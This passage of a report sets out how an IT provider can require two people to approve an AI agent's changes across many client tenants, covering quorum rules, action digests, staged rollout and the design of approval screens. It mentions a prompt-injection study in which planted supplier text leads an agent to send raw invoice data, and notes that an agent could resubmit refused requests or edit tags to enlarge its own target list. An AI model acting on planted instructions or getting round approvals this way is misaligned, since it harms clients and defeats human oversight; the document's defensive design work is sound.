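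By default, all signatures must fall within 15 minutes of the first. This is meant to limit how long an attacker with one approval has to obtain another. Fifteen minutes is short for reading a list of 38 tenants, particularly if the service manager doesn't start until the engineer has finished. The provider could set a longer window, or ask both to read the request first and sign at about the same time. The window is a weak defence because the executor compares the times stated in the signed records and, according to the draft itself, someone could backdate them.

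### Any two approvers, or two in a fixed order

EP-QUORUM offers two modes. In threshold mode, any two eligible approvers are enough, in either order. In ordered mode, each approver has a numbered place. If the policy lists an engineer, a service manager and a director in that order and requires two approvals, the engineer must approve first and the manager second, and the director can't replace either of them.

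A fixed order makes sense when one person's work depends on another's. The mail engineer can check sign-in records for devices that still use the old method, and the service manager can then decide whether the help desk could handle the calls. Broadcom's *Add approvers to policies so any one of those assigned can approve* describes a working system that emails the action to the next approver after each approval. After the last approval, an authoriser provides a temporary credential with only the rights the action needs.

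Earlier versions of EP-QUORUM could not prove that people approved in order, because each signature referred to the statement that the previous approver was going to sign. Someone could prepare all the statements in advance and collect the signatures in reverse order, and the result would still look correct. In the September 2026 version, the later approver signs a fingerprint of the earlier approver's finished signature, which doesn't exist until that person has signed. This shows that the later signature depended on the earlier one, but not that the later approver read anything. The draft claims no formal proof of the new method.

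For most providers, a threshold is probably better than a fixed order. With a fixed order, one person's holiday can block every request. If the engineer and the manager each take two hours to get to a request, approval takes four hours in sequence but only two in parallel. The provider can keep most of the benefit of a fixed order by requiring one approval from each role, in either order.

### Why one refusal should end the request

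Suppose the mail engineer refuses the request because of the scanners. If the system then asks another approver, the request can still get two approvals. The engineer's objection, which may be the only informed opinion, then has no effect.

Suppose each approver independently has a 30% chance of approving a harmful request. If a single refusal rejects the request, it passes only when the first two people to respond both approve it, which has a 9% chance. If refusals don't count and the request needs any two approvals from a team of three, the chance rises to about 22%. A larger team makes it easier to reach an approver, but it raises the chance further, to 47% for a team of five.

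AWS counts votes, so a team of three that requires two approvals can pass a request that one member has rejected. BeyondTrust's *Configure Approvals*, the guide to a product that controls access to passwords and servers, describes a stricter rule. An approver can overturn a colleague's approval by refusing, at least until the scheduled access begins, but nobody can overturn a refusal. In Schrock's drafts, a refusal permanently ends the authorisation that the approver was asked to sign. In the group's overall decision, it counts only as signed evidence that the executing system can take into account.

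If each approver wrongly refuses 5% of good requests, two approvers who can each veto will block nearly 10% of them, whereas a vote of two out of three will block less than 1%. But a wrong refusal does less harm than a wrong approval. If a mail change is wrongly refused, the provider has to discuss it and submit a new request, whereas a wrongly approved one stops 212 mailboxes.

The refusal may also turn out to be right for only some of the tenants. In that case the agent or the technician should propose the change for the other 35. This is a new request that needs two new approvals, and its record should link to the old request and show why it was refused. Otherwise an agent could keep resubmitting the request for all 38 tenants until it reached two people who hadn't heard about the scanners.

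### What the second approver learns from the first

If the two approvers work in sequence, the system can either show the first decision to the second approver or hide it. If the service manager can see the engineer's note that sign-in records for three tenants were missing, for example, they could follow that up instead of checking all 38 tenants again. Schrock recommends showing earlier decisions for high-value requests that follow a fixed order. One reason is that a hijacked approval system could show each approver a different version of the request, which is easier to notice if each of them sees what the other decided.

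The later approver loses independence, though. A manager who sees that a mail specialist has already approved a mail change has a reason to stop reading. If each approver passes 30% of harmful requests, the same invented figure as before, two independent approvers both pass a harmful request 9% of the time. If the manager follows the engineer in half of all cases, the figure rises to nearly 20%. The engineer may also read less carefully, believing that the manager will catch anything important. Schrock similarly warns that responsibility can spread across a group in which nobody feels decisive.

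Existing systems differ in how much they show about earlier approvals. In BeyondTrust's product, anyone who opens a request after a colleague has approved it sees that it already has one approval. In Fireblocks, which companies use to hold and move digital assets, a program that looks up a request can specify whether to receive no details of the quorum, only the counts, or the names of those who have already approved, according to Fireblocks' *Get a single approval request*.

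A reasonable compromise is to share the facts but hide each approver's decision until both have decided. The service manager would see the engineer's note about the missing records, but not whether the engineer had approved. Both would then see each other's decisions during the 15-minute delay before the command runs, and either could still cancel. The compromise is imperfect because a note can reveal its author's opinion and colleagues talk to each other.

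### When approvers are away

An unanswered request should expire without running. All three products follow this rule, and AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* treats silence as a rejection. If requests instead went ahead unless someone objected in time, an agent could change 38 clients over a long weekend.

The time limit is a compromise between convenience and fresh information. With a 24-hour limit, a request that arrives on Friday evening will have expired by Monday morning. With a 14-day limit, a client might install a new scanner between the engineer's approval and the manager's review. One working day seems about right for the mail change, since the agent can easily prepare the request again with current information.

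Many requests expire only because nobody knew about them. Intune doesn't notify anyone when a request arrives or changes status, and Microsoft advises contacting approvers directly in urgent cases. A Microsoft employee said in March 2026, less than two weeks after the Stryker attack, that Microsoft was investigating notifications. Until Microsoft adds them, a provider that uses Intune has to send its own. An agent could send these, as long as the message links to the approval system and doesn't ask people to approve by replying.

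A larger pool of approvers helps more than a longer deadline. If each approver has an 80% chance of being available on a given day, two named people are both available only 64% of the time. With a pool of three, at least two are available 90% of the time, and with a pool of five, 99%. AWS therefore advises requiring fewer approvals than there are people on the team. Each additional approver adds an account that an attacker could steal, so a pool of 20 would be excessive for a provider that handles a few such requests a week.

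Approver pools also shrink unnoticed as people leave or stop answering. In March 2026, AWS added test requests that check whether approvers respond, and AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends running one every 90 days. The tests matter because changes to an AWS team need the team's own approval, so if too few active members remain, nobody can add new ones. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting*, the customer then has to open a support ticket explaining the business impact and wait for AWS to review the case.

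Intune can deadlock in a similar way if an administrator requires approval for role changes before giving the approvers their own role, because assigning that role then needs an approval that nobody can give. Microsoft's remedy is to delete the policy, assign the role and recreate the policy.

A provider can also let an approver name a deputy. Schrock's draft on receipts limits a deputy to powers that the absent approver holds and has chosen to pass on. It recommends no more than two steps of delegation, with a signature for each. The deputy must also be someone other than the remaining approver. If the mail engineer goes on holiday and names the service manager as deputy, the manager still has only one vote, and the provider needs a third person.

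### Emergencies

AWS warns that its approval system may be a poor choice for operations that can't wait. The mail change could become one of these if attackers start using stolen passwords at 3 a.m., because leaving the old sign-in method on until both approvers wake up may do more damage than turning it off.

Under the provider's five-tenant limit, the on-call engineer can already protect up to four clients alone, without special powers. An exception needs to be considered only if an attack affects five or more.

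In some emergencies, it is safest to keep the quorum and make it easier to reach. AWS does this for its isolated backups. If an attacker controls a customer's main account, the customer can still recover the backups, but only after the approval team agrees. This works because the customer sets up the team before the emergency. A short delay is worth accepting because giving one person access to every backup could complete the attack.

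Turning off a sign-in method is easier to reverse, so the provider could let one on-call approver approve it alone, with a second person reviewing the decision afterwards. The exception should cover only actions that the provider has listed in advance, and only the tenants under attack. The system should alert every other approver immediately and end the on-call approver's extra power after a few hours. The agent may prepare the request, but a person has to declare the emergency.

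The reviewer should look at the change on the next working day and have the authority to reverse it. Deletions should never qualify for the exception, because a later reviewer can't reverse them. The provider should also count how often staff use the exception. If they use it every week, the provider has a one-person rule in practice and needs more approvers on call at night.

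## Tying the approval to the exact action and list of clients

Once the mail engineer and the service manager have both approved, the executor changes 38 tenants. Their approvals protect those clients only if the executor runs what they read. The approval system therefore has to tie each approval to one exact action and list of tenants, so that the executor can detect any later change.

### Why a looser approval is risky

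If a technician approves a whole session, such as an hour of work on mail settings, the agent could finish its work on the old sign-in method in ten minutes and spend the other fifty making changes that nobody has reviewed. In Schrock's example, a fraudulent email leads an employee to change a payee's details. The employee has signed in properly and has permission to edit payees, so a control that checks only the session would not detect the fraud.

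Approving a tool does not limit which tenants the action affects, because the tool that turns off a sign-in method in 38 tenants can also turn it off in all 60.

The agent usually writes the description of the action, so it can be wrong even though it looks more precise. Both approvers might agree to "turn off unused sign-in methods", and the executor would then run a command that turns off a method 212 mailboxes still use.

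An approval tied to the exact action can still cause harm if it never expires or can be used more than once. For example, a payroll bureau could pay every employee twice if its software resends an approved request after a dropped connection.

### From the target list to execution

The approval system first looks up the target list. For example, if the agent asks for every tenant in a group called "old mail sign-in", the system might turn that into 38 tenant identifiers. It should do this itself, with read-only access, so that the list doesn't depend on the agent copying it correctly. Identifiers are safer than names because clients change their names and two dental practices can share the same one.

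Next, the system writes the action in one standard form. Such systems often use JSON, a text format made of labelled values. In JSON, the labels can come in any order, the spacing can vary, and 4.50 means the same as 4.5. These differences don't change the content, but each one would produce a different digest. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, also known as RFC 8785 (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020), sets out rules that leave only one way to write any given content. The rules remove spacing between items, sort the labels, fix the format of numbers and forbid duplicate labels.

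The scheme keeps lists in their original order, so the provider's system has to sort the tenants first. Otherwise, the same 38 tenants in another order would give a different digest. The scheme can also round very long numbers, which could turn two different tenant numbers into the same one. Storing identifiers as text avoids this. RFC 8785 is an informational document, not an internet standard, although Schrock's drafts rely on it.

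The system then computes the action digest by putting the text through a hash function, usually SHA-256, which turns text of any length into 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second action with the same digest. The example's record might look like this:

```
action      turn off old mail sign-in method
script      mail-signin, version 7, digest e41b...
tenants     t-003, t-004, t-007 ... t-059   (38, sorted)
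mailboxes   4,120, listed by identifier
waves       2, then 8, then 28 tenants
digest      b83e...04d1   (covers everything above)

attempt     one-time number 7Qx2..., start before 17:00
engineer    signed b83e...04d1 at 10:12
manager     signed b83e...04d1 at 11:40
used        no
```

The record includes a digest of the script because the name alone would let someone edit the script after the approvals.

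Each approver's device signs the digest together with a one-time number and an expiry time. In Schrock's August 2026 draft, every approver gets a separate one-time number, and all of them also sign a shared number for that approval attempt. Suppose the engineer signs on Monday, the request expires, and the manager signs an identical request on Thursday. Both signatures cover the same digest, so without the shared number somebody could present them as two approvals of one request. The system that relies on the approvals, or another system it trusts, has to issue the shared number.

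Before running the stored action, the executor recomputes its digest and compares it with the digests the approvers signed. It also applies the quorum test, checks the expiry time and confirms that the approval hasn't been used. It then marks the approval as used and starts the stored action, taking no new instructions from the agent. The executor must check for earlier use and mark the approval in a single indivisible step, or two copies of the executor could both find the approval unused and both start the action.

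Sometimes the executor can't complete a check, for example because the directory of approvers' keys is offline. Schrock's draft has a separate result for this, "indeterminate", which never counts as a pass.

A signed record can't show that an approval was used only once, because a second executor with its own list of used approvals may have run the same action. In the June 2026 version, Schrock claimed that anyone could confirm offline that a person had approved an action "exactly once", but dropped the claim in the August revision for this reason. The provider should therefore have one executor, or several that share one list.

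### When a 39th tenant joins the group

Suppose the executor is due to start at 16:00, and at 14:00 a colleague adds a 39th tenant to the "old mail sign-in" group. The executor runs the stored action, so it changes only the 38 listed tenants. If someone adds the 39th tenant to the stored list, the digest changes, neither signature matches and the executor does not run.

A badly designed executor would look up the group again at 16:00 and change all 39 tenants it found, even though the two approvals covered only 38.

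The 39th tenant needs its own request. Under the provider's rule, changes that two people have approved don't count towards the running total, so this request needs only one approval. It takes little extra work and ensures that no tenant's system changes just because someone later edited the group.

### The precedent in European payment rules

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) addresses the same problem in online payments. A customer who confirms a payment generates an authentication code specific to the amount and the payee, which the regulation calls "dynamic linking". Article 5 makes the code invalid if either changes, so a thief who intercepts a code for €45 to a plumber can't use it to send €4,500 to someone else. Article 4 lets the payment company accept each code only once.

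For a batch of payments, such as a payroll run, the code must be specific to the total amount and to the payees. The Central Bank of Malta asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) whether this meant every account number in the file, since a file might contain thousands. The EBA answered in *Dynamic Linking for batch payments* that it does, and that modifying, adding or deleting a single account number must invalidate the code. This is the closest precedent for the 39th tenant. A digest makes the requirement easy to meet because it is the same length for 38 targets as for 38,000.

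As written, though, the batch rule ties the code to the total but not to each payee's share. Swapping two employees' salaries would leave the total and the list of payees unchanged. An action digest is stricter if the stored action includes the exact setting or amount for each target.

The EBA says in a second answer, *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, that payers should be able to check the list of payees if they wish. A valid code therefore shows which list the payer authorised, but not whether they read it. The regulation also concerns one payer who proves their identity in two ways, such as with a phone and a PIN, so it offers no precedent for requiring a second person.

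### Carrying the details to an approver's phone

Approvers are often away from their desks, so the system has to send the details of an action to their phones and return a response that the executor can check. Several specifications cover parts of this process.

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which Fernandez and colleagues wrote for the OpenID Foundation, sends a request to a person's own device without going through the browser. For example, a bank teller can use it to ask a customer to confirm their identity. The request can include a message, which should be short because its purpose is to help the person match two screens. The specification's sample message is "W4SCT", and a list of 38 tenants wouldn't fit.

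*Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents*, from the sign-in software company Auth0, applies CIBA to agents. In its simplified sample code for an agent that trades shares, the approval covers a permission called "example:trade", and the person reads a one-line question from a template in the application's code. That permission doesn't limit how many shares the agent can trade. A provider that copied the sample for mail settings would be approving the use of a tool, without limiting which changes the agent makes or which clients they affect.

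OAuth is a widely used framework for giving software limited access to a service. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, added a structured field that can describe an action in detail, such as a payment of €123.50 to a particular account. Software can put the same field in a CIBA request, which largely solves the problem of the short message. The server must refuse a request that contains anything it doesn't recognise in this field, such as a misspelled or invented parameter.

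RFC 9396 lets each deployment decide how to show the details on screen. If they travel through the user's browser, the user can alter them unless the software signs them or sends them directly to the server. The server may also fill in details later, such as the accounts a user picks, but for the mail change it would have to do this before the approvers sign. An entry grants every combination of the values it lists, so one with two commands and 38 tenants grants both commands in all 38, even if the agent needed the second command in only one.

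*OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026), a May 2026 draft, requires the system that the agent is trying to change to write and sign a description of the action. The agent must pass this description on unaltered, and anything it adds is only advisory. After approval, the agent gets a token for that one transaction. If each client's tenant issued its own challenge, the approvers would receive 38, so the executor at the provider should issue one for the whole batch.

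The authorization receipt in Schrock's draft, part of the EMILIA Protocol (EP), also keeps the signed digests in a form an auditor can check later without contacting the provider. In the strongest version, the approver must unlock the signing key with a fingerprint or PIN. The approver's device must build its display from the same text that produced the digest, not from a separate description.

| Specification | What the approval is tied to | What remains unproved |
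|---|---|---|
| CIBA | A request, with an optional short message | Whether the message described the action that ran |
| RFC 9396 | Structured details of the access granted | What the screen showed, and whether the software used the access only once |
| Rosomakho's draft | One transaction, as described by the target system | Whether the approver read the description |
| EP receipt | The digest of one exact action | What the screen showed, and whether the real-world effect followed |

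None of them can prove that the approver understood the action. Schrock says the protocol's gravest risk is that a person may sign one action while believing it is another. The signatures would also be valid if the service manager read all 38 names but never thought about scanners.

Schrock classifies deployments by where approvals are checked. The check is strongest when the system that performs the action verifies the approvals itself. Microsoft 365 wouldn't check the invented provider's signatures, so the provider's executor belongs to the middle category, in which the check sits between the agent and the credentials. Schrock expects this to protect well against an agent's errors and planted instructions, but someone who controls the executor's code can bypass it. There is little evidence for the protocol so far. The procedure for checking approvals before execution has one reference implementation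 and 27 test cases, all in the same repository.

### A frozen list or a rule

The alternative to a frozen list is to approve a rule, such as "all tenants with the old sign-in method on", and let the executor find the matches when it runs. The matches then reflect any changes since the approval. If a criminal is sending fake invoices to the provider's clients, a rule that blocks the sender for all clients also protects a client who joins tomorrow.

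People who approve a rule also can't be sure which tenants it will match when it runs. If the provider bought a competitor with 25 clients, a rule that matched 38 tenants at approval could match 63 when it ran. If the agent can edit what the rule tests, such as a tag on a tenant, it could also change its own target list. Schrock's draft requires new approvals if an agent's plan grows beyond what people approved.

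The European Commission's payment rules allow some standing approvals. A customer can confirm a list of trusted payees once, and the bank may then skip the full check when the customer pays them. The same applies to regular payments of the same amount to the same payee. The payees remain fixed in both cases, and the customer must confirm again to change the trusted list.

A list of clients fixed at approval suits changes that are rare, hard to reverse or likely to affect clients differently. If changes are frequent, easy to reverse and work the same way for every client, the approval can instead cover any client that matches a rule, preferably one with an end date and a maximum number of matches.

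For the mail change, the provider does best to freeze the list of mailboxes and use a rule only to remove some from it, for example any that have used the old method in the past 90 days. People join and leave the 38 clients all the time. If 1% of the 4,120 mailboxes are new each month, about two appear every working day, and an approval that became invalid each time would be useless. New mailboxes instead wait for the next request, and if a scanner starts using the old method after the approvals, the executor skips its mailbox. This is looser than the EBA's answer, under which deleting a payee also invalidates the code. That is acceptable here because skipping a mailbox only delays an improvement, whereas leaving someone out of a payroll run does real harm. The removal rule must be part of the action that the approvers sign.

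### Running the change in waves

Two people can approve the wrong action, so the executor should change the 38 tenants in waves, for example two on Tuesday, eight on Thursday and the remaining 28 the following Tuesday, with staff watching for problems between waves. The approvers should sign this schedule as part of the action, because otherwise someone could merge the waves without invalidating the approvals. The 17:00 deadline applies to the start of the first wave, and the later waves run under the same approvals.

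The benefit depends on how common the fault is. The table assumes that the tenants come in random order and that staff notice any fault in time to stop the next wave.

| How the change runs | Tenants harmed, if the fault affects 3 of 38 | Tenants harmed, if it affects all 38 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All at once | 3 | 38 |
| Waves of 2, 8 and 28 | 1.9 on average | 2 |
| Waves of 2, 8, 14 and 14 | 1.4 on average | 2 |

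If a command is wrong everywhere, waves limit the damage to the first two tenants. They help much less with the scanners, because the first wave has only a 15% chance of including any of the three dependent tenants. All three have a 39% chance of being in the last wave, when it is too late to protect them by stopping. On average, the first wave harms 0.16 tenants, the second 0.56 and the last 1.17, for a total of 1.9. Splitting the last wave in half therefore helps more than making the first one smaller.

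The average rises to 2.4 if staff notice the fault in only half of the waves it affects. It falls to about 1.1 if the provider puts one of the three affected clients in the first wave and notices the fault there. The provider doesn't know which clients those are, but it can start with clients that have old equipment instead of the two smallest or friendliest. The first clients take a risk that benefits the others, so the provider should ask their permission beforehand. It should also try the change on its own mailboxes before anyone else's.

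The waiting period has to be long enough for the fault to appear. An office scanner will probably fail within a day, but a program that emails payslips at the end of the month won't fail until then. Longer waits also prolong exposure. With two working days before the second wave and three more before the last, eight tenants keep the weak sign-in method for two extra days and 28 keep it for five, a total of 156 tenant-days. That is reasonable in an ordinary week but not while attackers are using stolen passwords.

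### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers without releasing it in waves. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks. Withdrawing the update didn't repair them. In many cases someone had to restart the computer in a recovery mode and delete a file by hand.

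CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. The faulty update was a different kind of file, which defined the suspicious behaviour the software looked for, and CrowdStrike sent these files to everyone at once so that customers had the latest protection. According to the company's analysis, the software supplied 20 pieces of information where the new file called for 21, and the automated checker missed the mismatch because of a bug.

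A second approver would probably have missed this too, because the checker had passed the file and earlier files of the same type had worked. Sending the file to a small group of machines first would very likely have caught the problem, since affected computers crashed soon after receiving it. CrowdStrike then began releasing these files in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them. It also corrected the checker and made the software test for missing information.

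The case did not involve an AI agent, but it is a good argument for making changes in waves in any system that one company controls for many others. It also shows the danger of exempting a type of change because it is routine or urgent.

### Stopping, retrying and undoing

Before the first wave, the provider should set the conditions for stopping, because staff who have already changed ten tenants have a reason to explain away a few complaints. One condition might be that more than 2% of the mailbox users in any tenant can no longer sign in.

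The condition applies to each tenant separately because a failure rate for the whole wave could hide one tenant's problems. The three dependent tenants have about 71 affected mailboxes each, out of an average of 108. If only one of them were in the last wave, its failures would make up 2.3% of that wave's mailboxes but 65% of its own. The executor should also count only devices that signed in successfully before the change, because the change is meant to make attackers' attempts fail too.

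When a wave meets a stop condition, the executor should cancel the remaining waves. Continuing requires a new request and two new approvals, because the approvers now have evidence they lacked the first time.

Some commands fail without returning a result. For example, if the connection to a tenant drops halfway, the setting may or may not have changed. The executor should record the result as unknown until it has read the current setting, and should not try again before then. These retries are part of the same run, so they don't break the single-use rule.

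The executor saves every mailbox's old setting before changing it, so that it can roll the change back. A rollback should restore the saved setting rather than turn the old method on, because some mailboxes may have had it off before the change. The original request should include permission to roll back, so that an engineer can restore mail at night without finding two approvers. That permission should cover only the mailboxes that have stopped working, because restoring all 38 tenants would bring back the weak sign-in method for 3,908 mailboxes that don't need it.

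### A separate record for each client

A client whose mail has stopped working is entitled to know what the provider did. But an EP receipt would be the wrong thing to send, because it contains the whole action, including the names of the other 37 clients.

The executor should write a separate record for each tenant. Each record would list the old and new settings, the time, the result, the roles of the two approvers and any rollback. It would leave out the size of the batch and the tenant's place in the waves, and use a reference number that no other client's record shares. The provider would keep the full record for its own staff and auditors.

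This is enough for most clients, but they have to trust the provider's word that two people approved the change to their tenant. If a client such as a bank wants proof, the provider can build a Merkle tree. It computes a digest of each tenant's entry together with a random value, then combines the digests in pairs until only one remains. The approvers sign an action that includes this final digest. If the provider pads the list to 64 entries with dummies, the bank needs only its own entry, its random value and six other digests to recompute the final one. Schrock's receipts also use a Merkle tree, to prove that a log contains a particular receipt.

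The six digests don't reveal the other clients' names or how many there are, and the random values stop anyone from testing guesses. Two clients who compared their proofs could still tell that they were in the same batch.

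## What an approver needs to see

An approval can match the executed action exactly and still be wrong if the approvers did not understand what the action would do. Atlassian (2022), which hosts project-tracking and document software, describes such a case in its review of an outage that April. A script that had passed the company's normal peer review deleted 883 live sites belonging to 775 customers, some of whom waited up to 14 days to get their sites back.

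### How a reviewed script deleted 883 sites

Atlassian wanted to remove an old add-on app from its customers' sites because the main product now did the same job. One team asked another to run the deletion and supplied a list of identifiers, but the list mistakenly identified the customers' entire sites instead of the app on each site. The deletion tool accepted both kinds of identifier and deleted whatever they referred to, without warning which kind it had received.

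The peer review covered which operation the script called and how, but nobody checked what the identifiers referred to. A trial in the company's test environment couldn't have revealed the mistake, because the identifiers didn't exist there. Atlassian then ran the script on 30 live sites and it worked correctly, but those 30 identifiers came from an earlier, correct list. The run with the wrong list took 23 minutes. The first customer opened a support ticket eight minutes after that run began, but Atlassian's monitoring raised no alert because the deletions went through a standard process.

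The successful run on 30 sites is a warning to any provider that makes changes in waves, because a successful first wave is evidence about the later ones only if all the targets come from the same list, prepared in the same way. The mail change meets this condition, since the approvers sign one list that covers all three waves.

A second reviewer looking at the same script and identifiers would probably have approved it too. A line reading "delete 883 entire customer sites" would have been much harder to miss, and software could have produced it by looking up what type of object each identifier referred to. Atlassian focused its remedies on deletion itself. It blocked bulk site deletions and promised a waiting period before any data is permanently deleted. In a later update, Atlassian (2022) reported that fewer of its services could delete anything.

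### What approval prompts usually show

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys the public documentation of 21 agent systems in commercial or general use as of April 2026. Fifteen of them prompt a person to approve actions while the agent works. The barest prompts, such as the default in the general-purpose agent Manus, contain only a request to allow the action, with no context. Others show the raw command, which few people other than technical users can judge.

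A few systems explain why an action is risky, and coding tools often show a file before and after the proposed edit. The coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot offer a summary that the user can expand for detail. But Wang and colleagues found that prompts are most informative for file edits and whole plans, and least informative for single commands, which people are asked to approve most often.

A raw-command prompt for the mail change would accurately list a script name and 38 tenant identifiers, which is roughly the information Atlassian's reviewers had. Breeze's card already improves on this by flagging an action's wider reach. The survey leans towards coding tools, where people mostly review changes to their own projects, so it may not describe products built for service providers.

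The survey also lists the answers a prompt can offer. Many systems add "always allow" to the usual yes and no, and each click permanently expands what the agent may do without asking. A card for cross-tenant actions shouldn't have that button.

### Four approval screens compared

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the content of the approval screen matters. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for approval to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the file to its contents and to the user's original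 restriction.

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned each to one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a full log in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence of the action.

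| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time | Workload score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| With instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Harmful approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first screen and the third, and by another 8.3 points when the same facts were reorganised. The second drop may be due to chance. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the estimate was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. People were also about five seconds faster with the organised screen than with the log,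 though the interval for that difference only just excludes zero.

Participants took at least twice as long with the better screens as with the bare description, found them more demanding, and approved slightly fewer harmless requests. The lower approval rate matters more at a provider, where far fewer than half of requests are harmful. If 2 requests in 100 were harmful and the study's rates still applied, moving from the first screen to the fourth would stop about 0.6 more harmful requests per 100 and wrongly block about six more harmless ones. That tradeoff is still worthwhile for cross-tenant actions, because a wrong refusal does less harm than a wrong approval, but it would not be for routine changes to a single mailbox.

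Organising the facts didn't help with every kind of request. When the harm depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the organised screen. The numbers are small, but Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a long chain of steps.

The fourth screen follows four principles. It repeats the user's instruction word for word. It shows the exact action that will run, taken from a trusted record, and the system checks again if the action changes after the review. It combines the action and the relevant history into a single statement of the consequence. It also links every claim to the events that support it and marks any missing evidence. The study tested all four principles together, so it can't show which matters most.

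It also tested reviewers one at a time, and no request involved more than one client. It therefore doesn't measure what a second approver adds or how people cope with a list of 38 tenants.

### When a better display makes people too confident

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a risk in well-organised screens. In the study, 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Each judged some answers using the agent's ordinary log of steps and others using a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked them to the evidence.

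With the new display, people who spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, down from 271. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73%. But when people missed an error, their average confidence was higher, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The study had only twelve participants, and the interval for the effect on confidence nearly reaches zero, so the effect is a reason for caution but isn't established.

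One plausible cause is that the marks beside the requirements came from the agent's own reasoning. If the agent mistakenly judged a requirement to be met, the screen showed a green tick. In an earlier study by the same team, an agent's log listed three items in a shopping cart, and the participant believed the log even though the browser showed two.

People also accepted wrong answers because the agent's method looked sensible. In another of the team's studies, participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the steps and 65% when they saw a checklist of requirements. The two displays were used for different tasks, which weakens the comparison. The result still suggests that a card should begin with what will happen to the clients and make the agent's steps available to anyone who wants them.

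Passing tests can reassure people in the same way. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks didn't catch, and the instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants readily noticed faults that made a check fail, but they fixed the hidden fault in only 28 of the 71 tasks that had one. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

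Those who fixed a hidden fault spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't. Some of the extra time may have gone on the repair itself, so the figures don't prove that forcing people to slow down would make them find more faults.

### A card for the mail change

The invented provider's card for its two approvers, the mail engineer and the service manager, might look like this:

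```
REQUEST 2207                          two approvals needed

WARNING      Mail will stop for 212 mailboxes at 3 clients.
             Sign-in records are missing for 2 clients.

INSTRUCTION  "Clean up old sign-in methods"
             from R. Osei, technician, today 08:52

CHANGE       Old mail sign-in method: ON -> OFF
             script mail-signin, version 7

REACH        38 of 60 tenants, 4,120 mailboxes

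                              mailboxes   used in 90 days
  STILL IN USE  Alder Dental        112                74
                Brook Freight       105                71
                Carrow Legal        109                67
  NO RECORDS    Dunmore Vets         96           unknown
                Elm Books            94           unknown
  NOT IN USE    33 tenants        3,604                 0  [open]

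SCHEDULE     2 tenants, then 8, then 28
UNDO         Restores each mailbox's saved setting.
             Takes about 20 minutes for all 38 tenants.
             Tried on our own mailboxes only.
             Does not resend mail that failed meanwhile.
TESTS        No faults in our own 25 mailboxes.
             None of them used the old method.
NOTES        Mail engineer: "Have asked Dunmore and Elm
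             for their records."
AGENT'S EXPLANATION (nobody has checked this)
             "The method is obsolete and safe to turn off."
NO ANSWER    The request expires today at 17:00 and nothing runs.

[Refuse]    [Remove tenants and resubmit]    [Approve]
```

This layout is design advice. It borrows from the screens tested in the three studies, but none of those studies tested a card that covers several clients.

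The warning comes first because even an approver in a hurry has to read it. *Clean up old sign-in methods* is a loose instruction, and approvers can see from the technician's own words that the technician never chose these 38 clients. They can then ring the technician and ask. The instruction gives them much less to check against than "summary totals only" did in the study by Hossain and colleagues, so the provider could also print any restriction from a client's contract here, such as a ban on changes at the end of the month.

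The approver sees the setting's value before and after the change, described in ordinary words because the service manager may not read scripts. The software should take both values from the stored action that the action digest covers. The number of affected tenants appears beside the provider's total, so the approver can see at once from "38 of 60" that the change affects most clients.

The card's undo field should list how long it would take to undo the whole batch, whether anyone has tried it, and what will stay lost. The word "reversible" would be too vague. Atlassian could already restore a single deleted site, but it had no quick way to restore hundreds. Its first method needed about 70 steps and would have taken three weeks to bring everyone back, so its engineers devised another during the outage.

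The test field shows that the test was weak. The provider tried the change on its own mailboxes and nothing broke, but none of them used the old method, so the trial could not have shown what happens to a scanner that does. If the field reported only "no faults", it could falsely reassure an approver, just as the passing checks falsely reassured the programmers.

The card shows the first approver's notes but not the decision. If the request expires unanswered, the approval system should tell the agent that nobody refused the request. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design choices for the software that runs an agent's tools, describes how a program that shuts down with a request still open can record the request as refused. The provider's technician would then think someone had objected to the change.

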